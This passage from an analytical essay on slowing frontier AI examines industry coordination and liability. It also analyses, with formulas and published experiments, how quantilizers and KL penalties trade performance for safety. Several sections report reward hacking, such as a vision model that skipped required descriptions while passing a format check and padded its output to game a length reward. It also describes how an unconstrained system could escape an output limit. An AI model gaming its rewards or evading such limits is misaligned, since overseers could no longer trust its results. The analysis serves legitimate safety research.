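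The middle versions also raise a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for reasons like this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) offers legislative proposals and regulatory guidance to help leading AI companies cooperate on safety. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Tools for checking compliance are also lacking. The statement that AI companies' employees signed in July, quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, includes the line "The world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace."

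### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry can't restrain itself, even if its leaders mean well. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it hasn't led him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

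Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. Without that backing, he thinks evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators on similar salaries would depend on people with money in Anthropic.

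This is a serious objection to voluntary agreements, but not to enforced limits. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports slowing AI down and wants governments to do it. He expects that companies would slow themselves down to avoid ruinous fines if they were liable when their products hacked websites and governments strictly enforced the rules. In the example above, liability would cost the firm 4 for every unit of *d*. Its most profitable stopping point would move from 5 to 3, so it would have its own reason to keep the tighter limit.

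Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a firm can't pay more than it owns and may expect to profit for years before anything goes wrong. It also works only if courts can trace the damage to a particular system and reach the company responsible, which may be abroad.

Karpf somewhat overstates his disagreement with Amodei. The September essay already called on governments to require other leading developers to admit evaluators, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation. Both men now want the state involved, but they differ over how far the industry should shape the rules. History supports Karpf's warning that companies tend to ask for regulations that suit them.

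### Spending a lead

A developer with a lead over its competitors may be able to keep a limit without anyone else's agreement, at least until it has finished some task or solved some safety problem. It even helps that the limit is easy to remove, because the developer plans to remove it.

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who proposed building a task-directed AI before anything more ambitious. Such a system does limited jobs that people give it and has no open-ended goal of its own. If its owners ask for one pink car, it paints one car pink and stops. Yudkowsky hoped that a single well-chosen task might stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, leaving time to solve the remaining problems.

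Limiting a system's task doesn't by itself limit how hard the system optimizes. A maximizer told to paint one car can always raise its chance of success, for example from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it may use enormous resources to do so. The developer therefore still needs an optimization limit. But a task that would change the whole competitive situation is likely to need plans that people would almost never think of, and a quantilizer that imitates people will rarely choose those. A leader may do better to use limited systems for ordinary safety research, but that takes a long time.

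How much time a lead provides depends on what the limit does. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, and its limit slows its research by a fraction *s* while its rival carries on at full speed. The lead lasts

$$\frac{L}{s}$$

months. A six-month lead is gone after six months of complete standstill, but it lasts five years if the limit slows research by only 10%. Some limits may not slow research at all. If a KL penalty makes every model about as good as an unrestrained model from two months earlier, a developer that is six months ahead could keep the penalty indefinitely and still lead by four. That changes once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because a weaker model then means slower research and the gap closes month by month. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is thus also a reason to expect limits to use up a lead faster.

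The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If the rival loses half as much speed as the leader, the lead lasts twice as long as the formula implies.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high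 confidence, how to make a superintelligent system safe, even with help from AI systems. International coordination is therefore probably necessary.

If Lifland is right about both durations, a lead won't be enough on its own. He gives no figure for either in that argument, and both he and Amodei are relying on judgement about how many years safety research needs. They are also considering slightly different questions. Amodei's year or two is supposed to "greatly reduce" the risk, while Lifland asks how long it would take to make the risk very small. A developer could cut a 20% risk to 5% in two years and still need another decade to reach 0.1%. Amodei does say in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland acknowledges he is inferring that Amodei thinks this depends little on other countries.

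Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. He would therefore use up the US lead as a fallback, and rejects doing so only as the main plan.

Most individual companies probably have an even shorter lead, since their nearest competitor is often in the same country. An American developer two months ahead of another can't limit its systems much on its own without losing its lead, even if both are well ahead of China. Rules that bound all American developers would let them share the national lead. How much time that gave them would depend on how much the rules slowed them and how closely Chinese companies could follow.

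## How much performance a limit gives up in theory

How long a lead lasts and how tempting it is to drop a limit both depend on how much performance the limit gives up. Shah and colleagues expected quantilizers to lose a significant amount but gave no figure. For an idealized quantilizer, a little algebra gives both the loss and the protection the developer gets in return.

### The guarantee and its proof

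Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under a *q*-quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, drops the rest, and divides what is left by *q* so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action inside the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, an action on the boundary at most that, and every other action has probability zero. So for every action

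$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that the proxy leaves out, where *h* is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{c}{q},$$

where *c* is the average harm under the base distribution. This is the bound that Demski and Garrabrant started from.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best rule that offers this guarantee, according to MIRI. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, the bound would fail if all the harm came from that action. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible pattern of harm therefore has to keep every action within that 1/*q* cap. The highest-scoring way to do so is to fill the top-ranked actions up to the cap, which is what a quantilizer does.

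The requirement that *h* is never negative is restrictive. If half of all ordinary business decisions had large unforeseen benefits and the other half had equally large unforeseen costs, the hidden effects would average zero under the base distribution, but the top tenth by proxy score might contain only costly decisions. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit and hidden benefits are unlimited, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them.

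### How the score rises as *q* shrinks

Let *z* be the proxy score at which the top fraction *q* begins and *m* the average score above it. If scores under the base distribution follow a normal curve, *m* equals the height of the curve at *z* divided by *q*. The table compares this with a much heavier-tailed Pareto distribution, in which the share of actions scoring above *x* is 1/*x*³ for *x* ≥ 1. The last two columns give a quantilizer's average score, in standard deviations above the base average.

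| *q* | Distance from base (nats) | Bound on harm | Normal scores | Pareto scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 × base | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 × base | 2.67 | 6.31 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 × base | 3.37 | 15.59 |

With normal scores, cutting *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.91 standard deviations, and cutting it again to 0.001 adds 0.70. A further cut to 0.0001 would add only 0.59. Each cut raises the bound on harm tenfold, so a cautious developer has good reason to stop early. With Pareto scores, the gain grows from 4.31 standard deviations for the first cut to 9.28 for the second, because each tenfold cut multiplies the raw score by about 2.15. A firm that keeps *q* at 0.1 while its rival cuts it to 0.001 falls 1.6 standard deviations behind with normal scores and 13.6 with Pareto scores.

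The distance column gives the KL divergence, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Apart from any action on the boundary, every action a quantilizer takes is 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, so the logarithm in the KL formula is always ln(1/*q*), and so is its average. This makes it possible to compare quantilizers with other limits. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if scores have tails no heavier than a normal curve's, no method of any kind can raise the average score by more than

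$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation for normal scores. At the three distances in the table the ceiling is 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 standard deviations. The quantilizer reaches 82%, 88% and 91% of it.

A KL penalty can reach the ceiling itself when scores are normal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain for a model that solves the penalized training problem perfectly. It is

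$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big],$$

where β is again the size of the penalty. For normal scores this works out to the same number as Mroueh's ceiling, and for other scores it can be lower.

At the same distance from the base distribution, a KL penalty gives up less of the score than a quantilizer does, but it also protects less against rare actions. Suppose an action has a proxy score of a million and the base distribution would choose it once in a billion times. A system under a KL limit could choose it once in a thousand times while moving only about 0.013 nats from the base, and its average score would rise by 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer can choose it at most once in a hundred million times. With normally distributed scores, a 0.1-quantilizer gives up 18% of the possible gain in score, which is a small loss for the added protection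 if the action is a disaster.

### What the extra score is worth

All these figures measure the proxy, and a developer who loosens the limit may gain much less on the true objective. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true value, whatever the value of *q*. A rival with a smaller *q* still has the better product, but its lead in true value is only half its lead in proxy score.

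Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a system that picks at random among everything scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the base average if the score's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, because almost everything with a very high score is there through error. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising without limit.

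In the table's Pareto column, the cautious firm is really far behind only if the heavy tail consists of real value, as it might in drug discovery, where a few compounds could be worth far more than the rest. If the tail consists of errors, the firm's rival has used its extra optimization to find them.

Lowering *q* can suddenly turn gains into losses. Suppose true values follow a standard normal curve and the proxy is exact except for one action in 10,000, a hack that it ranks highest but that is worth no more than an average action. The true value of a quantilizer's choice then averages 1.75 at *q* = 0.1, 2.64 at 0.01 and 3.06 at 0.001. At 0.0001 it is zero, because only the hack remains. A developer who tested each setting in order would see real improvement until the last step. Demski and Garrabrant feared this kind of failure, but the example also supports the objection, since a firm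 that stopped at 0.1 would have passed up a lot of real value.

KL penalties, which are meant to keep a system close to a reference model, can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to that model, without any gain in true value. Their tests on two reward models mostly suggested light tails. For one of them, the highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by 0.03. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

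Even with light tails, a weaker penalty magnifies errors quickly. In the formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use, if the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, where β is the strength of the penalty. The factor is 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when it is 0.5, and about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

Without a limit, a single error in the proxy can cause a catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. The four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, and the last causes a crash. If the proxy is right about the first three but values the crash at 1, a maximizer will crash the trains every time. The paper proves that if people regard no outcome as perfect, any training that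 tolerates even one such error can let a catastrophic proxy through. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure and mention quantilizers as a way to do it. In their own example, however, a quantilizer achieves little with a poor base distribution. If all four settings are equally likely, the base distribution has an average value of 0.5. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.75 raises that to 0.53, and one with *q* = 0.5 lowers it to 0.45.

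### Longer tasks cost more

The table describes a single choice, but an agent that writes software or runs a business makes thousands. MIRI noted that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each step separately, the caps multiply, so over ten steps at *q* = 0.1 a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This is a problem when the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as a series of small code changes that together disable a safeguard. If each step has its own separate harm, the total is at most ten times the base level.

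A developer who wants the tenfold bound to cover combinations of steps too has to accept a lower score. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each step at 0.1 adds 17.5 to the total score on average. Ranking whole ten-step plans and choosing from the top tenth adds only 5.5, since good and bad steps partly cancel out within a plan. Quantilizing each step at *q* = 0.79, so that the ten caps multiply to ten, adds 3.6. With a hundred steps, the whole-plan method adds 17.5, while quantilizing each step at 0.1 adds 175. The performance lost to a strict guarantee therefore grows with the length of the task, which makes the limit harder to keep under competition, because developers are now selling agents for long tasks.

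### Averages and contests

In a contest that only the higher score wins, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations means almost certain defeat. If a 0.1-quantilizer and a 0.001-quantilizer each draw one action from the same base distribution, the 0.1-quantilizer has a 1% chance of drawing from the top 0.001, where all of the other's actions lie. Even then it wins only half the time, so it wins about 0.5% of contests. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, including for normal and Pareto scores.

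Smaller differences in *q* give a smaller advantage. A 0.1-quantilizer wins 25% of the time against a rival at *q* = 0.05 and 45% of the time against one at 0.09. In general, the quantilizer with the larger *q* wins with a probability of half the ratio of the smaller *q* to the larger. A firm that loosens its limit slightly therefore gains a slight advantage at once, even if no one notices the change in average quality.

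These odds also assume that the proxy decides the contest. If the judge sees true value instead, then with the equally variable normal errors described above, the 0.1-quantilizer beats the 0.001-quantilizer about 14% of the time. That is still a low chance, but it is nearly thirty times as high as when the proxy decides. A limit therefore hurts a system's chances less when people choose after living with the results for a while.

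### When other people bear the harm

To see how far a developer would loosen a quantilizer when part of the harm falls on others, suppose it values its system at the average score *m*, less the share *s* of the harm that falls on itself, and treats the worst case as the forecast. It then picks the *q* that maximizes

$$m - \frac{s\,c}{q}.$$

As *q* grows, *m* falls at the rate (*m* − *z*)/*q*, because the quantilizer starts to admit actions that score only *z*. The expected loss from harm falls at the rate *sc*/*q*². The best *q* is where the two are equal:

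$$s\,c = q\,(m - z).$$

If scores are normally distributed, the right-hand side is 0.0473 at *q* = 0.1, 0.0034 at *q* = 0.01 and 0.00028 at *q* = 0.001. If *c* is 0.0473, a developer bearing all the harm would choose *q* = 0.1. The table shows what happens as the developer's share of the harm shrinks.

| Share of harm borne | Developer's best *q* | Average score | Bound on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
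| All | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.47 |
| 1/14 | 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.7 |
| About 1/170 | 0.001 | 3.37 | 47 |

At a share of 1/14, loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the developer's position by about 0.6, while the bound on harm to everyone else rises from 0.44 to 4.4. This calculation doesn't involve rivals, so a monopolist with the same share would loosen its limit just as far. Some of the loosening that people blame on competition would therefore happen without it.

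Heavier tails give a developer more reason to loosen the limit. With the Pareto scores used earlier, and *c* again set so that a developer bearing all of the harm would choose 0.1, one bearing a little over a fifth of it would choose 0.01, and one bearing about 1/22 would choose 0.001.

These figures are illustrative and rely on the worst case, because the bound *c*/*q* assumes that all the harm lies in the top-ranked actions. If the harm were spread evenly over the base distribution, expected harm would stay at *c* for any *q*, and choosing a small *q* would add no harm. Real systems probably fall in between. Few developers could quantify *c*, and one that estimated it at a tenth of its real size would choose almost the same *q* as one that bore a tenth of the harm.

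### Limits on output length, and cheaper limits

A different limit gives about the same performance as a quantilizer. The system may look for the very best plan, but it must state that plan in a fixed number of bits. A fixed procedure that anyone can rerun could produce a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution of a 0.001-quantilizer. About one plan in 1,000 on the list belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, and the first of these is a fair sample of what the quantilizer would choose. Thirteen bits can point to any of the first 8,192 plans, and the chance that none of them belongs to the top fraction is about 0.03%. An optimizer with thirteen bits, plus a fixed number to describe the procedure, can therefore match the quantilizer nearly every time, and it will usually do better because it chooses the best of these plans.

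The comparison also works roughly in reverse. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, the best short plan has a noticeable share of the probability, and a quantilizer with a small enough *q* will do as well as that plan. The two limits are equivalent up to a constant number of bits, but the constant could matter a great deal because ten extra bits correspond to a thousandfold change in *q*.

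Quantilizers are equivalent to restricting what a system can output only in terms of score, so the equivalence is not a reason to give up on them, even though many safety researchers already consider output restrictions inadequate. Choosing the best of 8,192 random plans can make a particular plan up to 8,192 times as likely as under the base distribution, while the quantilizer caps this increase at 1,000 times. If the system may output any short plan, and not just a position on the list, there is no cap. It could then output an instruction to build a maximizer and obey it, which is very short but which people carrying out ordinary tasks hardly ever follow.

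With normal scores, the quantilizer already gets most of what any method could get at the same distance from the base distribution, so a developer who wants a limit that gives up less performance can't expect much from replacing the quantilizer alone. Improving the base distribution would help more. If its average rises by one standard deviation while its spread and average harm stay the same, a 0.1-quantilizer scores 2.75, slightly more than the 0.01-quantilizer scored with the old base, and the bound on harm is still ten times the base level.

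Better training methods may recover some performance too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their theoretical limit with common methods on two tasks, summarizing posts and answering harmful requests safely. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best came close to the limit at every distance they tested. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short, so a developer that uses either may be able to get a higher score without moving further from the reference model. Best-of-*n* selection also makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as before, because an answer can't be chosen unless it appears among the *n* draws. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a little below the 1.75 of a quantilizer with the same cap. However, the developer has to generate *n* answers for every question.

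A more accurate proxy would let a developer optimize harder at the same risk. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging several reward models divides the loss from their errors by roughly the square root of the number of models, provided the errors cancel out on average. Averaging would not remove errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward confident answers.

The limit could also vary with the question. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that samples some answers and estimates the shape of the upper end of their scores to set how hard to select. It selects aggressively when high scores are rare and more cautiously when many answers score close to a fixed maximum. The paper calls this second case a heavy tail, but it is quite different from the Pareto case. Such a limit lowers performance only on questions where the method classes the proxy as risky.

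However, rivals can copy most of these improvements. If two firms have the same improved base distribution and proxy, the firm at *q* = 0.1 still beats the firm at *q* = 0.001 on proxy score in only 0.5% of single contests. The improvements reduce the pressure to drop a limit only if the careful firm can keep them to itself, or if they make the product so good that a higher score no longer attracts customers.

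## What experiments show about the cost of limits

In experiments on trained systems, the effect of limits on performance has ranged from a large loss to a small gain. Much of this variation comes from what the experimenters measured. A limit can lower the score a system is trained to raise and still improve results on the true objective, or it can protect abilities that the score doesn't measure.

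### Quantilizers in three control tasks

In 2019 Carey altered three standard test environments so that each had a flawed proxy. In one, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy is the in-game score. The designer wants a high score but doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

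To build the quantilizers, Carey collected recordings of people doing each task, ranked them by the proxy, and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction *q*, with *q* from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a maximizer trained on the proxy and an imitator trained on all the recordings.

The maximizers got high proxy scores and poor true results in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which limit optimization, had better true performance than the maximizers in every task. But they clearly beat the imitator, which ignored the proxy, only in the hopping robot task at *q* = 0.01. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than the imitator.

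Carey chose proxies bad enough to make a maximizer fail, so the experiment can't show how much performance a quantilizer loses when the proxy is fairly good, as commercial developers hope theirs will be. The pinball result is also a problem for the theory, because pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer's guarantee applied. A shortage of data may explain that result. The top 1% of the recordings was about 38 for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. A developer with millions of examples would have less trouble.

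### Training reasoning models without a KL penalty

The KL penalty offers a better test, because researchers have trained many recent language models both with and without it. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Typically, the model attempts a mathematics problem eight or sixteen times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the working behind the right answers more likely. GRPO, the usual algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group and includes a KL penalty in its standard form.

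*DAPO* (2025), by Yu and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities, describes the training run mentioned earlier, which left out the penalty because reasoning models move far from their starting point. The paper also replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the final answer, because reward models are prone to reward hacking. It doesn't give the safer reward as its reason for dropping the penalty.

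The resulting model scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. An earlier model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained from the same base scored 47 after twice as many training steps. The paper doesn't measure how much removing the limit contributed to the higher score. It starts from a plain GRPO run at 30 points and attributes the rise to five other changes.

One of those five changes loosened a limit. GRPO normally stops rewarding a change once a single update has raised the probability of a word by 20%, so a word with a probability of 1% gets to about 1.2%. *DAPO* raised that ceiling to 28%, which added two points. This kind of limit restricts how fast a model changes but not how much it eventually changes. Another of the five tightened a restriction by penalizing answers that ran too long, which added three points.

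In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the penalty directly by training two open-weight models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used three training algorithms, with and without a penalty of β = 0.04, then tested the models on mathematics and on things the training had not rewarded. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers to factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better. The table gives their GRPO results for the smaller model, including results with a modified penalty they designed.

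| Training | MATH problems solved (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 48.9 | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0 | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| Standard penalty | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| Modified penalty | 60.0 | 46.5 | 0.132 |

The standard penalty halved the gain in mathematics but prevented nearly all of the damage to factual accuracy, which fell by 14 points without it. The other two algorithms gave the same pattern, and the penalty lowered MATH scores by 9 and 11 points. On the larger model, it lowered them by about 12 points under all three algorithms. A developer selling a mathematics tool would consider this a heavy loss, but one selling a general assistant might well prefer the model with the penalty.

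Li and colleagues trace the damage to how training assigns credit. Rewarding a right final answer strengthens every step that led to it, including mistaken steps that did no harm, while penalizing a wrong answer weakens every step, including the good ones. To separate the two effects, they trained one version only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. Without a KL penalty, the version trained on right answers reached 50% on MATH and became overconfident. The version trained on wrong answers fell to 29%, below its starting score, and its TruthfulQA score dropped to 31%. The KL penalty helps because it applies to each word separately, so it preserves the parts of an answer that were already sound.

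The program that checked the answers graded them correctly, so none of this is reward hacking in the usual sense. The score was accurate for mathematics, but it was only a proxy for a good product because it left out everything else that people want from a language model.

### Smaller costs, and a case of collapse

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, found a similar trade-off in a model that reasons about images. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the model started at 57.8 and reached 60.5 with the standard penalty and 64.1 without it. On MathVerse, a second test, the gap was 1.4 points. The model without the penalty learned faster at first but then got worse, while the penalized model kept improving slowly. The unpenalized model also did worse on general tests throughout training.

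A firm that drops the penalty and stops training near the peak gets the better reasoning score, but it has replaced one limit with another, early stopping, and it has to know when the score has peaked. That is easy enough with a benchmark whose answers are known, but the benchmark won't show the loss of general ability.

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in three ways, each with and without a penalty of β = 0.001. The penalty hardly changed the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

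| Reward used in training | With penalty (%) | Without penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 53.37 | 53.97 |
| Correct answers, plus a bonus for brevity | 52.64 | 52.82 |
| Correct answers, plus a bonus for relevance | 54.13 | 53.31 |

The relevance bonus rewards answers that the model would have been unlikely to write without seeing the question. Removing the penalty raised accuracy slightly when the reward was correctness alone and lowered it slightly when the reward included this bonus, which is a proxy the model can pursue at the expense of accuracy. That fits the theory that a limit helps most when the score is imperfect. However, removing the penalty also helped slightly when the reward included the brevity bonus, which is a proxy too. The differences were under one percentage point, which suggests that a penalty this weak barely reduces accuracy in mathematics. Han and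 colleagues kept the penalty in their main runs.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about distances and directions in videos of rooms. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, they report that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Their evidence is a curve showing how well the model kept to the required answer format, so it supports the claim about collapse better than any claim about final accuracy. They suggest that this particular kind of problem may be the cause. Commercial reasons alone would be enough for a team in their position to keep the limit.

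The same tiny penalty didn't stop the model from gaming its rewards. One version was rewarded for describing what it saw before answering, but it learned to skip the description while keeping a format that passed the check. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, it padded its output with empty formatting. Their most accurate small model was trained with no format reward. It scored 35.4% on their main test, up from 23.3% before training, while the better of the two versions trained with a format reward scored 31.2%. In this experiment, removing a bad proxy helped more than very weakly limiting how hard the model pursued it.

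### How loose these penalties are

The coefficients in these studies run from 0.04 down to 0.0001, and the size of the loss roughly follows them. A simple bound gives an idea of how much each allows. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training can then raise the average reward by at most 1. A model that solves the penalized problem perfectly never accepts a charge larger than the reward it gains, so

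$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

| β | Most drift it can allow (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 |

A 0.1-quantilizer moves 2.3 nats from its base distribution. To move 25 nats, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in 70 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because the studies scale their rewards and penalties differently and real training usually stops well before it reaches the bound. Still, even the strictest penalty in these studies is far looser than the quantilizers that safety researchers have in mind. Developers accept a penalty of 0.001, but this is therefore only weak evidence that they would accept a tight limit.

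A penalty allowing 25 nats could still lower MATH scores by ten points, probably because the answers are long. If an answer runs to 500 words or word fragments, 25 nats averages 0.05 for each, which leaves little room to change how the model reasons throughout. Quantilizers lost more performance on long tasks for a similar reason.

Li and colleagues also tried only one strength of the standard penalty, 0.04, which they took from common practice. A penalty of 0.01 might have kept most of the factual accuracy while reducing mathematics performance much less. The ten-point loss was measured only at 0.04, and a developer under competitive pressure would look for a setting with a smaller loss before giving up the penalty.

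### Making the penalty cheaper

Several groups have looked for ways to keep the benefits of the penalty and avoid most of the loss. The modified penalty in Li and colleagues' table compares the new model with a blend of itself and the reference model, rather than the reference model alone. In their main setting the blend is 80% new model, so the new model can be at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely as the blend to choose any word. This caps the penalty for each word at ln 1.25, or about 0.22 nats, before β scales it down.

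If the reference model would use a word once in a million times and the new model uses it half the time, the standard penalty is about 13 nats for each use, and the modified penalty is 0.22. The smaller penalty lets the model adopt unfamiliar steps that training consistently rewards. The model gained 19 points in mathematics, compared with 20 without a penalty, and lost only 2.4 points on TruthfulQA.

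That trade-off is excellent for ordinary use, but it gives poor protection against rare, disastrous actions, because the cap removes most of the penalty for actions the reference model would almost never take. Factual accuracy and calibration held up in the tests, but those tests measure everyday behaviour rather than the rare actions a quantilizer is supposed to guard against.

Hong and colleagues weaken the penalty on hard questions. If *d* is the share of a model's attempts at a question that fail, they multiply the charge on a correct attempt by

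$$f(d) = 1 - e^{\,e(d-1)}.$$

A correct attempt receives 74% of the standard penalty for moving away from the reference model when half the attempts at a question fail, and 29% when seven out of eight fail. The model can therefore learn more freely from a rare success, while easy questions and failed attempts keep it close to the reference model. With this change it scored 66.1 on MathVista, higher than with the standard penalty or no penalty. The final model, whose training also penalized long wrong answers, improved on the general tests as well.

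Despite the title of *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) keep the penalty too, but reduce it wherever the reference model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. In a small test, a language model with 85 million parameters learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained further on eight-digit numbers. Its errors came mostly at a few points where the extra digit required something new. Under the standard penalty, the model often went back to its old mistakes at those points. Under the reweighted penalty, it kept what it had learned and became much more accurate.

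Vassoyan and colleagues' version suits a safety argument better than Li and colleagues' does, because when the reference model is confident, anything to which it assigns almost no probability still receives nearly the full penalty. Its weakness is that the reference model can be confidently wrong, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address this.

All three papers propose a new penalty, so their authors had some reason to make both the standard penalty and the lack of one look bad. Even so, the results suggest that developers can redesign a limit so that it reduces performance only slightly, rather than keeping it unchanged or abandoning it. Whether the redesigned version still counts as a limit depends on what they wanted it to prevent.

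### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also keep the penalty at full strength but change the reference model it is measured against. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference model at regular intervals with a copy of the current one. The penalty is meant to prevent sudden changes, because the training rewards short reasoning, and a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Updating the reference still lets the model change a lot over many small steps.

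The effect on total drift is easy to work out in the ideal case. A model that solves the penalized problem perfectly multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the reward. If the developer then resets the reference model and trains again, the same factor applies a second time. After *k* rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

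where π_ref is the original reference model. Ten rounds at a given β therefore end in the same place as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong.

The KL divergence from the original model can grow faster than the number of rounds. If scores follow a normal distribution and each round moves the model 0.5 nats from its current reference, the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds. After ten rounds it is 50 nats, and the average score has risen by ten standard deviations, compared with one after a single round. The training software never reports more than 0.5 nats because it measures divergence from the current reference.

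Real training rarely solves each round completely, so the true drift will be smaller. A developer that rarely resets the reference model also keeps more of the original restraint. But Ayoub and colleagues choose both the reset interval and the penalty strength to maximize accuracy. A team that tunes a limit this way will keep it only as tight as performance requires. The limit remains because it helps training, but it no longer holds the model near any fixed point that people have examined and decided to trust.

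### Who kept the penalty, and why

The table shows how several projects with open-weight models handled the penalty. One of these projects, MM-Eureka, trains models to reason about images, and Hong and colleagues describe its choice.

| Project | What it did with the penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Dropped it | Reasoning models move far from their starting point anyway |
| MM-Eureka | Dropped it in the first stage and restored it in the second | To even out performance across subjects |
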